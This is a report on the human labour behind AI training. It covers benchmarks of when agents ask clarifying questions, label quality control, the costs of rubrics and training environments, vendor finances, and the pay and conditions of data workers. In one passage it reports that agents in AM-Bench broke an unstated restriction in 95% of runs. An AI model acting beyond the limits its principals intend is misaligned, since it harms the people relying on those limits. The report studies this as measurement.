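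On a separate test of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for the larger GPT-4o. On clear questions, the share it answered without asking fell from 90% to 72%. If a needless question is as bad as a wrong guess, training improved the model's decisions only for users whose requests are ambiguous more than about a third of the time. A wrong booking is usually worse than an unnecessary question, so a scheduling assistant could benefit from the training even if a smaller share of its requests were ambiguous.

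### Do current models ask when they should?

A model that can recognise an ambiguous request may still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but when simply asked for an answer, none sought clarification more than about 5% of the time. The models were old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and many also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so the recognition rates may overstate their ability to detect ambiguity.

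Newer models differ widely in how often they ask for missing details. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks that agents could otherwise do and let the agents question a simulated user. On 100 tasks that involved connecting several software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% without the simulated user and 78% with it. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. In a fifth of the tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail without asking, so GPT-5.2 must have asked needlessly in at least 17% of its attempts.

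These rates depend heavily on the set-up, so a single figure for how often a model asks means little. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in others that the user was very busy. When told the user was busy, it asked 124 questions instead of 266, and its score improved by 16.7 points instead of 25.6. On simulated office tasks, they found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which drew on the same family of tasks, reported rates of 52% and 23%.

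*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, in which each task has three to five gaps that an agent discovers only after it has started. The agent can ask a simulated person about them. The table gives the results for writing database queries, where a task counts as a success if any of three attempts worked.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
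|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On programming tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to ask for missing information. The rate is low partly because an agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four in a task only 14% of the time, if its misses are independent. Scale AI, which produced both this benchmark and *LHAW*, sells training data, so it benefits from showing what models still lack. But the models could do the work, since they solved most of the same tasks when given full information.

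*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in 20,160 runs. Agents asked questions in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, 16% when background information was missing, and 5% when a restriction was missing. In a scheduling task, for example, one version left out the ban on reading certain protected material. Agents finished tasks with a missing restriction as often as fully described ones, but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. This is a severe way to score them, since nobody had told them the rule. Agents may ask less about restrictions because they can finish a task without knowing what to avoid, whereas they get stuck if they don't know what to produce.

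The *harness*, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools, had more effect than the model on how often runs produced questions. When instructions were incomplete, one harness produced questions in 27% of runs, and the other three did so in 9% to 11%.

Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that instructions alone made models ask about everything or ask vaguely. It instead rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, and adds a separate bonus or penalty based on whether the request needed a question. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked about 86% of vague instructions and made the right decision on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

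Asking more clarifying questions is not enough to ensure a right answer. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), agents were told to ask ten questions before writing a database query, but only about half of the questions addressed a real ambiguity. The rest were unimportant, or the user couldn't answer them. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) found that models quickly learned when to ask but still often gave a wrong final answer after the user replied.

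### What quality control catches

Most checks on trainers' work assume that each item has a right answer, so they work well for marking dates in an email but less well for deciding whether to ask about Sam.

Written guidelines remove disagreements that come from trainers' differing habits. The *HelpSteer3* guidelines tell trainers to ignore small typos unless two answers are otherwise equal, and to consider length only when everything else is tied. A guideline could also settle the coffee request by requiring the assistant to ask whenever two contacts share a name. Kappa would rise because all the trainers would follow the rule, but the rule might still annoy the user who sees the same Sam every month.

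Developers can also slip in test items whose answers they already know. These help catch people who click at random, who have about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right on ten items with two options each. But if an item is ambiguous, the "known" answer is just the opinion of whoever wrote it. A thoughtful trainer who disagrees will be marked wrong, and those who stay on the project will learn to predict the writer's opinion.

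Having several trainers label the same task helps catch mistakes. If each trainer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But suppose 60% of all trainers think the assistant should make a booking and 40% think it should ask the user first, with good reasons on both sides. A panel of five will vote to book about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. Adding trainers makes the result look more certain, even though the minority still has good reasons to disagree.

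Some projects discard items that trainers disagree about. The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out samples with high disagreement. This removes careless work, but also some of the requests that could teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions.

Reviewers catch faults that don't show up in any statistic, such as a task that no real user would set. Each *HiL-Bench* task went through five or six rounds of independent human review, and Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that did not have a single, unambiguous resolution. That makes scoring fair, but it excludes requests that two people would reasonably answer differently. A reviewer can also make the same mistaken assumption as the trainer. If both assume that "Sam" means Sam Ortiz, neither will notice the gap in the request.

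### When trainers ask a chatbot

All these checks also depend on the label coming from a person. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to summarise texts. From the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Workers had an incentive to do so because they could earn more by finishing faster.

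Summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers caution that the figure may not apply to other work. The figure also dates from 2023, and chatbots can now do far more of what trainers do, so the temptation to use them has probably grown.

Ordinary quality control could make the problem harder to see. A chatbot will pass most test items with known answers, and two trainers who paste the coffee request into the same chatbot will probably submit the same label. The developer, having paid for two people's judgments, would see a high kappa even though both labels came from one model's guess about Sam.

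## What does the human work cost, and how long does it take?

People who do this work told The Verge for *Feeding the machine* that spending ten hours or more refining a single rubric isn't unusual. A rubric may contain more than a dozen criteria, so ten hours works out to about 45 minutes for each. Even for a short criterion such as "Proposes a time next week when the user is free", the trainer has to try the wording on a model's attempts and change it when the scores come out wrong.

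### From one rubric to a training run

Suppose a developer orders 20,000 rubrics for one training run, near the low end of the range that people in the industry gave The Verge. Suppose also that each rubric takes ten hours and trainers earn $60 an hour.

| | One rubric | 20,000 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers' time | 10 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Trainers' pay | $600 | $12 million |
| Price, if the vendor keeps a third | $900 | $18 million |

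The 200,000 hours are about 100 years of full-time work. The $18 million pays only for the tasks' grading criteria and is 60% of what x.ai spent on research before its launch.

Older kinds of training data were much cheaper. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 requests for InstructGPT's reward model. If each ranking took ten minutes at $30 an hour (both figures are guesses), the work would have taken 5,500 hours and cost $165,000 in pay. The pay for 20,000 rubrics is more than 70 times that estimate.

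The $18 million could instead pay people to do the task itself. At $3.20 of labour per Calendar.help request, it would cover about 5.6 million requests. A small scheduling service could never recover the cost of such a dataset, but a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users might do so quickly if the training saved even a few minutes of human work for each user.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, including the means of scoring them. The $900 in the example is within that range. The interviewees had rarely seen prices of $20,000, and only for especially complex programming tasks.

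But their figures for contracts suggest that the average rubric takes less than ten hours. Contracts with vendors of training environments are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A $1 million contract would buy about 1,100 tasks at $900 each, so a developer would need 18 such contracts for its 20,000 rubrics. Large developers do buy from several vendors at once, but many of their rubrics probably also take much less than ten hours.

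The simulated software can cost less than the tasks that run in it. SemiAnalysis estimated that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If each copy supports 500 tasks, the software adds $40 per task for the website and $600 per task for the complex product.

Developers pay four to five times as much to be the only customer for an environment. A vendor that can find five buyers should therefore earn at least as much by selling the environment to all of them as by selling it to one exclusively.

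### What trainers earn an hour

The $60 in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because pay varies so much. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. At $400 an hour, the 20,000 rubrics would cost $80 million in pay alone.

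The $400 is the maximum for one kind of lawyer, and many listings for lawyers offer far less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertised pay from vendors' public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For each field, the table shows the median rate at the vendor that advertised the most and the vendor that advertised the least.

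| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps exist because vendors recruit in different countries, but large ones remain among roles open to US residents. For a typical kind of work among those roles, the best-paying vendor advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Advertised pay for law, medicine and finance combined ranged from $24 to $300. Jobs with the same title may also involve different work. For example, a vendor might want one lawyer to design a scenario and another to check that a contract is dated.

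The median of advertised rates will be higher than what most people on the projects earn if a listing for one specialist counts as much as a listing for 500 generalists. Mercor's Brendan Foody claimed an average of $95 an hour for his company's contractors and about $30 for those at Scale and Surge, according to *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*. Mercor's website listed about $45 an hour for generalists at the time, and Scale's listed $15 to $30.

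Mercor's total payments offer a check on Foody's average. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of The Verge's feature *You Could Be Next*, also reports that about 30,000 people work on Mercor's platform in a given week. If both are right, the average contractor receives about $930 a week, or about ten hours' pay at $95 an hour.

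Ten hours a week is a plausible average for people with other jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a children's doctor in San Francisco who works ten hours a week for Mercor. At that average, the 30,000 contractors do the work of about 7,500 full-time staff. The distribution behind the average is very uneven. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) cites a radiologist who earned about as much from an hour of this work as another contractor did in a week.

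### What developers spend and vendors keep

Nobody has good statistics on total spending. Investors and people in the industry gave The Verge a rough figure of more than $10 billion for 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, estimates in 2026 that spending across all vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the developers' internal work. The two estimates probably count different things, since vendors have grown so fast that spending is unlikely to have fallen.

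Vendors' figures are better documented, though most come from leaks or from the companies themselves. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, which implies that the whole company was worth about $29 billion. The remaining figures in the table come from *Feeding the machine*.

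| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in 2024 | $15 billion sought in 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Handshake AI | $150 million a year at its November 2025 pace | Not reported |
| Micro1 | $100 million a year at its mid-2025 pace | $500 million sought in 2025 |

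Companies in this industry often make their revenue look larger than it is by quoting *annualised revenue*, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) puts Mercor's annualised revenue in June 2026 at more than $2 billion, or about $167 million for the month. Mercor averaged $102 million a month in the first half of the year. The difference reflects fast growth, but Mercor will bring in $2 billion over a year only if customers keep ordering at June's rate.

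The second is to count everything customers pay, including the money that goes straight to trainers. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At June's pace, Mercor's yearly gross profit would be a third of $2 billion, or about $660 million, so investors valued the company at roughly 30 times that amount.

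Salaries, offices and computing come out of that third. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, which is a surprising budget for a company that sells human expertise. (Contractors are presumably not employees in this comparison.)

Mercor has told investors to expect a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. In the rubric example, a trainer who earns $60 an hour costs the developer $90. At a margin of 56%, the developer would have to pay $136 for the same hour, or the trainer's pay would have to fall to $40. Mercor could avoid both by selling the same data to several customers or automating more of the work. Developers can avoid the margin by hiring trainers themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house.

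### What happens when a customer leaves

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Only a few companies can afford to buy data on this scale, so every large vendor depends on a small number of customers.

The Australian company Appen sold annotation to technology companies before the current boom. Its market value fell 97%, from more than $4.3 billion at its peak in August 2020 to less than $130 million by December 2025. Five customers (Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon) supplied 80% of its revenue. *Feeding the machine* presents Appen as one of several former giants that lost customers or were left behind by a change in training methods.

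A vendor can lose customers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In June 2025, Meta bought nearly half of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta's rivals had been sending Scale projects that revealed what their models were bad at, so many took their business elsewhere. Handshake's founder, Garrett Lord, told The Verge that demand for its trainers tripled overnight.

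Scale recovered better than Appen did. By September 2025, it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to its interim chief executive, and the company told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since Meta's investment. Rival vendors could not have absorbed all of its work at once, and buyers like to have several suppliers. That preference had also allowed Scale's customers to leave quickly, since most already had accounts with its competitors.

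Mercor gained from Scale's trouble, but hackers attacked Mercor's software supply chain in March 2026, and Meta suspended its projects with the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats Meta as a lost customer, and Meta had not returned by late July. Mercor's revenue still rose because other developers were ordering much more.

Mercor is now trying to sell tests and training data to banks, software firms and other large businesses. It told investors in a fundraising document that it expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. To get there, it would need to find a great many smaller customers to replace the few that now provide nearly all its revenue.

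Losing a customer costs the vendor less than these revenue figures suggest, because most of its expenses are payments to contractors, which stop when the project ends. The contractors therefore bear much of the loss.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, argues that human data probably costs more than computing when training leading AI models. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the estimated 2024 revenues of large data vendors, including Scale, Surge and Mercor, with the reported computing cost of training six leading models of that year, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The vendors' combined revenue was about 3.1 times the combined computing cost.

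The result depends on what each total includes. Vendors' revenue covers everything they sold, for any model or purpose, including work for failed experiments and models that were never released. The computing total covers only the final training runs of six models, and leaves out the experiments that led up to them and the construction of data centres. Zhu and Kang state this restriction. Their comparison is useful for estimating the extra cost of one more training run, but it doesn't show that developers spend more on people than on computers.

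AI developers probably spend much less on human work than on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025. This implies that OpenAI alone spent about $9.5 billion on it in 2025, when the whole industry was spending over $10 billion on human data. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year, a large sum for a young market but small compared with spending on computing.

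Zhu and Kang's growth figure is harder to accept. They report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute the 88-fold figure largely to Mercor's rise from $1 million to $100 million a year. But Mercor was too small to have that effect on the industry's total. Scale and Surge together took in almost $2 billion in 2024, so an 88-fold increase would mean that the whole industry had earned little more than $20 million in 2023. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates, which one small, fast-growing company can dominate.

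They also examined two models whose developers had published the amount of training data and the cost of computing. Neither developer had published the cost of the data, so Zhu and Kang assumed $100 per example. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write all the training text from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

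| What is compared | Human cost | Computing cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry in 2024 (Zhu and Kang) | Vendors' revenue | Final runs of six models | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M1 (Zhu and Kang) | 140,000 examples, $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL (Zhu and Kang) | 600 examples, $60,000 | $360 | 167 |
| 64 models (Kandpal and Raffel) | Writing all the training text | Training each model | 10 to 1,000 |

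For MiniMax-M1 and SkyRL-SQL, the ratios would still be about 3 and 17 if each example cost only $10. But the $14 million for MiniMax-M1 is what the data would have cost if people had labelled every example. A developer that copied answers from another model, or collected problems that already had answers, would have paid far less. SkyRL-SQL is also unusual because its computing budget was only $360, less than almost any human work would cost.

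Kandpal and Raffel assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour. At those rates, a trillion words would take 556 million hours and cost about $2.1 billion. Both assumptions keep the estimate low, since few people can write a textbook or a computer program at 30 words a minute, and most writers would expect more than $3.85 an hour.

No developer pays this cost. People had already written the text for other reasons, and developers usually paid them nothing. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers should compensate them, hence the "should" in the title. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how much human effort goes into a model, but a poor guide to what developers would spend if they had to pay, because they would surely train on less text.

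For someone deciding how much to pay for one rubric, the most relevant comparison is with the cost of training on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* supposes that a model attempts each task 64 times and produces 500,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) at each attempt, at $15 per million tokens. One training run then costs:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480 per task

If the developer uses the task in five runs, training on it costs $2,400 in total, compared with $900 for the rubric in the example. Mechanize concludes that cheap tasks are a false economy. A developer that pays $200 for a carelessly made task and then spends $2,400 training on it may waste most of the $2,600.

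Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits if developers believe this. Its estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. With 16 attempts at each task and a computing cost of $5 per million tokens, five runs would cost only $200, less than the rubric. The general point still holds as long as the two costs are similar, because a bad rubric then wastes both the money spent on it and the computing time.

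### Why twice as many people don't finish in half the time

Simple tasks are easy to divide among many people. When the mattress company Eight Sleep wanted its beds to detect snoring, Centaur AI, a medical data company, recruited more than 50,000 people to label snores. Each person needed only a short instruction and a recording. Rubric work is harder to divide because trainers have to learn what the developer wants, and somebody has to check that they all learned the same thing.

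In principle, 1,000 trainers each working ten hours a week could finish the 200,000 hours in 20 weeks, and 2,000 could do it in ten. But the vendor first has to recruit the trainers, write the guidelines and test them on a small batch. Reviewers then have to check every rubric. The table assumes six weeks of preparation and one hour of review per rubric, by reviewers who work 20 hours a week. All these numbers are invented.

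| Trainers | Reviewers | Preparation | Production and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 6 weeks | 40 weeks | 46 weeks |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 2,000 | 50 | 6 weeks | 20 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 2,000 | 100 | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |

Increasing the number of trainers from 1,000 to 2,000 saves no time if there are still only 50 reviewers, because they can check only 1,000 rubrics a week and the rest have to wait. Doubling the number of reviewers as well cuts the total time by only 38%, because the preparation still takes six weeks.

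In practice, preparation would probably take longer for the larger team. Good reviewers tend to be experienced trainers, so the vendor has to take them off writing or train new reviewers. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard". Another said the company could not earn more because it was hard to produce more tasks at the required quality. An AI researcher worried about how to ensure that contractors were not simply using a language model.

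Large teams also produce more faulty work before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose the developer finds after three weeks that the guidelines never mentioned time zones, and every rubric so far needs rewriting. A team of 1,000 will have written 3,000 rubrics by then, for $1.8 million in pay, and a team of 2,000 will have written twice as many. Starting with a small group adds a few weeks but limits such losses.

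Vendors shorten recruitment by keeping far more people in their networks than they need. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, over 150 times the number who work in a typical week. Katya, the former journalist in The Verge's feature, waited a few weeks between her interview with Mercor's AI and her first job offer. The introductory video call for a later project began at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract.

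Such speed helps the vendor only if the project is ready for people to start. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and several days later a manager told everyone it was over. Mercor gave no reason. The client may have had enough data, changed its mind or found a fault in the work.

Delay also adds to the cost when the tasks have to be difficult for the developer's current model. A trainer who writes a "stumper" about the usual meeting with Sam and Priya writes it for the model available that week. If the project takes 46 weeks, the developer may have released several better models by the end. Some early tasks will then be too easy to teach the latest model anything, and the developer will have to pay for harder ones.

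## Who does the work, and under what conditions?

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do this work. The German development agency GIZ (2026) puts the number of data workers in the millions, disproportionately in poorer countries. *Data worker* is a wider term than human trainer and includes content moderators, who decide which posts and images break a platform's rules. Vendors' own figures measure different things. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, reports that Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates. That figure presumably counts everyone who has signed up, while Mercor's 30,000 counts those who work in a given week.

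Some published headcounts can't be right. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 companies that do data work with African staff, and lists one of them, Africashore, with 3,047,956 employees, more than Walmart has worldwide. The paper's survey of workers is more useful.

### Labellers, raters and professionals

Two recent surveys cover Kenya, where outsourcing firms such as Sama and Majorel have run offices for labelling and moderation. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports 134 replies to a ten-question survey sent to a messaging channel run by a data workers' collective. Of the respondents, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, which means many did both. Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, which probably means they had worked on an OpenAI project for an outsourcing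 firm.

Pidoux and colleagues designed their questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it to its network. They received 81 replies, nearly all from Kenya. All but three respondents had been content moderators, though 18 of the moderators had also labelled data. Of the 81 respondents, 67 had no job when they answered.

There is less evidence about the Philippines and India. x.ai and nate both used staff in the Philippines. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about a third were in India and another third in the United States. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes women in South Asia who label data in secret, on cheap devices, because of what their households expect of women.

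Many data workers in poorer countries have no office or employer. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers find microtasks on international websites, which treat them as independent "work providers". For *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), Posada interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, where many people took up this work when the economy collapsed.

In the United States, many general raters judge search results or chatbot answers for large technology companies while working for a contractor. The main study of US data workers is AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, which combines a survey of 160 people with 15 long interviews. (AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America. TechEquity is a campaign group.)

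| Workers | Pay | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | $0.50 an hour | The low end, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026) |
| Kenya, mostly labellers | $200 to $300 a month | Most common answer among 134 people |
| Kenya, mostly moderators | $251 to $500 a month | Most common answer among 58 people |
| United States | $15 an hour | Median in the survey of 160 people |

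About half of the group in Kenya, which mostly did labelling, worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earned $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour. The typical American respondent was paid for 29 hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the Americans relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

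Professionals hired by the hour are the newest group, and a few of them earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists office workers facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

These categories describe jobs better than they describe people. Lindsay, an illustrator in her fifties who spoke to Dzieza, did general labelling work for part of 2025, tagging videos for $21 an hour. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) reports Posada's argument that the terms of gig work are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

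### How far can the surveys be trusted?

Everyone in these three surveys chose to take part, and a union, workers' collective or campaign group ran or distributed each one. People with a grievance are more likely to hear about such a survey and to finish it.

In the American survey, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The share among all American data workers could be lower, because a union helped to run the survey and worried workers may have been more likely to answer it. If only half of all data workers had this worry, and they were six times as likely to respond as the rest, the survey would still find 86%. That difference in response rates is large but not impossible. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

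Pidoux and colleagues call their study exploratory and do not claim it is representative. Most of their respondents had already left the industry, which may have made them angrier than current staff, or freer to talk. The union members who helped design the questionnaire say they lost their jobs because of their campaigning, so they knew what to ask but were not neutral.

AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for the training platform Outlier and its competitors. Interviews like these and Dzieza's can show how a rule about working time leads to unpaid work, but not how many people this affects.

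The Mechanical Turk survey gives a milder picture. About 60% of the workers surveyed used the site to add to other income, and one in five called it somewhat or very unfair. People who found the work boring were six times as likely to call it unfair as those who found it engaging. Mechanical Turk is an open site for small tasks, so these results may not apply to a lawyer on a three-month project. But they suggest that the people who write to a union or a journalist may not be typical.

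Trainers in different countries and under different employers make the same complaints, so one bad manager is unlikely to be the cause. Nobody knows what share of trainers would make these complaints.

### Waiting, rushing and unpaid hours

Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone paid for 29 hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435. Including three unpaid hours of waiting lowers their average hourly pay to $13.59, and including eight lowers it to $11.76.

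Tasneem, who works for the platform Mindrift, told reporters supported by the Pulitzer Center that she spends much of her day refreshing her screen. To get onto a project called Elephant, workers had to post elephant emojis under the announcement, and those who were slow missed out. Katya, the former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed, also had to compete for tasks at Mercor. A manager would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone would drop what they were doing to grab as many as they could. She answered these messages at dinner and on the toilet.

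According to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier mostly did not pay workers for the hours they spent on training and in meetings. In the American survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, demands rose while pay and time limits fell. A retail expert had to write requests that the client's model would get wrong, and her time target for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that tracked her time and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request they couldn't answer. Vendors forbid workers from using chatbots this way because they are selling human judgement, but workers who break the rule have an advantage when honest workers can't meet the target.

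Some of the stopping and starting comes from how developers train models. Dzieza's sources in the industry describe the usual sequence:

1. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists.
2. The chemists finish a batch, and work stops while the developer tests what the data did to the model.
3. The developer asks for something slightly different, which takes longer than the vendor allowed for in its price.
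4. The vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster, and the next batch begins.

The developer may decide at any point that it has enough data, or switch to another vendor. A vendor that employed its chemists would have to pay them between projects, but it pays independent contractors nothing while they wait, so it has little reason to limit how many it signs up. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

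A screenwriter, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Vendors may get little notice themselves. A senior employee of one large data company told Dzieza that developers don't keep vendors informed, so vendors don't keep their workers informed either.

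### Monitoring and secrecy

Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which records what they do on their computers. It times their work to the second, and Mercor can deduct time that the program labels unproductive. Contractors who don't type for a few minutes get a message asking whether they have been working. Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI.

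This method suits some tasks better than others. Someone marking dates in emails clicks constantly, but someone deciding whether "we should get coffee sometime" is a real invitation may need to read a long thread and think, which a program that tracks keyboard activity would record as idle time. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, switched Insightful off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he went over the target time. Mercor's records would then understate how long his work took, and a manager who used them to set the next target would allow too little time.

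More than half of the workers Pidoux and colleagues surveyed had worked only on site. One moderator described nine-hour days with five-minute breaks, and a manager had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. Of those who answered questions about hours, 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% worked that long.

Most trainers never learn which company they are working for, and those who find out are not allowed to tell anyone. Developers want secrecy because projects reveal their models' weaknesses, but secrecy also makes it harder for trainers to find better work. A trainer who has spent a year writing rubrics for a leading AI company can describe the job to the next employer only in vague terms. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that this secrecy helps keep pay down, because people can't ask for what they are worth if they can't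 prove what they have done.

Workers can be dismissed without explanation. On DataAnnotation, a platform owned by Surge, they may log in to find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". One worker, a Texan with a master's degree in divinity, realised he had lost the job when the support button stopped working. He never found out whether he had worked too much, too little or too badly.

Rejecting work without explanation probably affects the data as well. *The Consensus Trap* finds that when workers fear losing their pay, they put aside their own judgement and guess what the customer wants. The developer may then mistake these guesses for real agreement among workers.

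### Distressing material

People who grade a scheduling assistant rarely see disturbing material, but other trainers have to look at violence and abuse so that a model can learn to recognise them or write about them accurately. For example, people must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene pictures before a system can write an autopsy report, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

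In the Kenyan survey of 134 workers, 89 had seen graphic content at work, and 60 saw it every day. They earned no more than the others, even among people with similar hours and experience. Pidoux and colleagues found that 54 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work reported high emotional stress, and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Those figures come mostly from moderators, whose job is to look at harmful material, so they would be too high for trainers in general.

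Content moderation and AI training overlap. A Time investigation cited by Pidoux and colleagues found that Kenyan staff at Sama earned less than $2 an hour for classifying disturbing material to train the systems behind ChatGPT. Sama described itself as an "ethical AI company". After criticism from the research group Fairwork, its management promised improvements, but legal disputes continued.

### The Musen project

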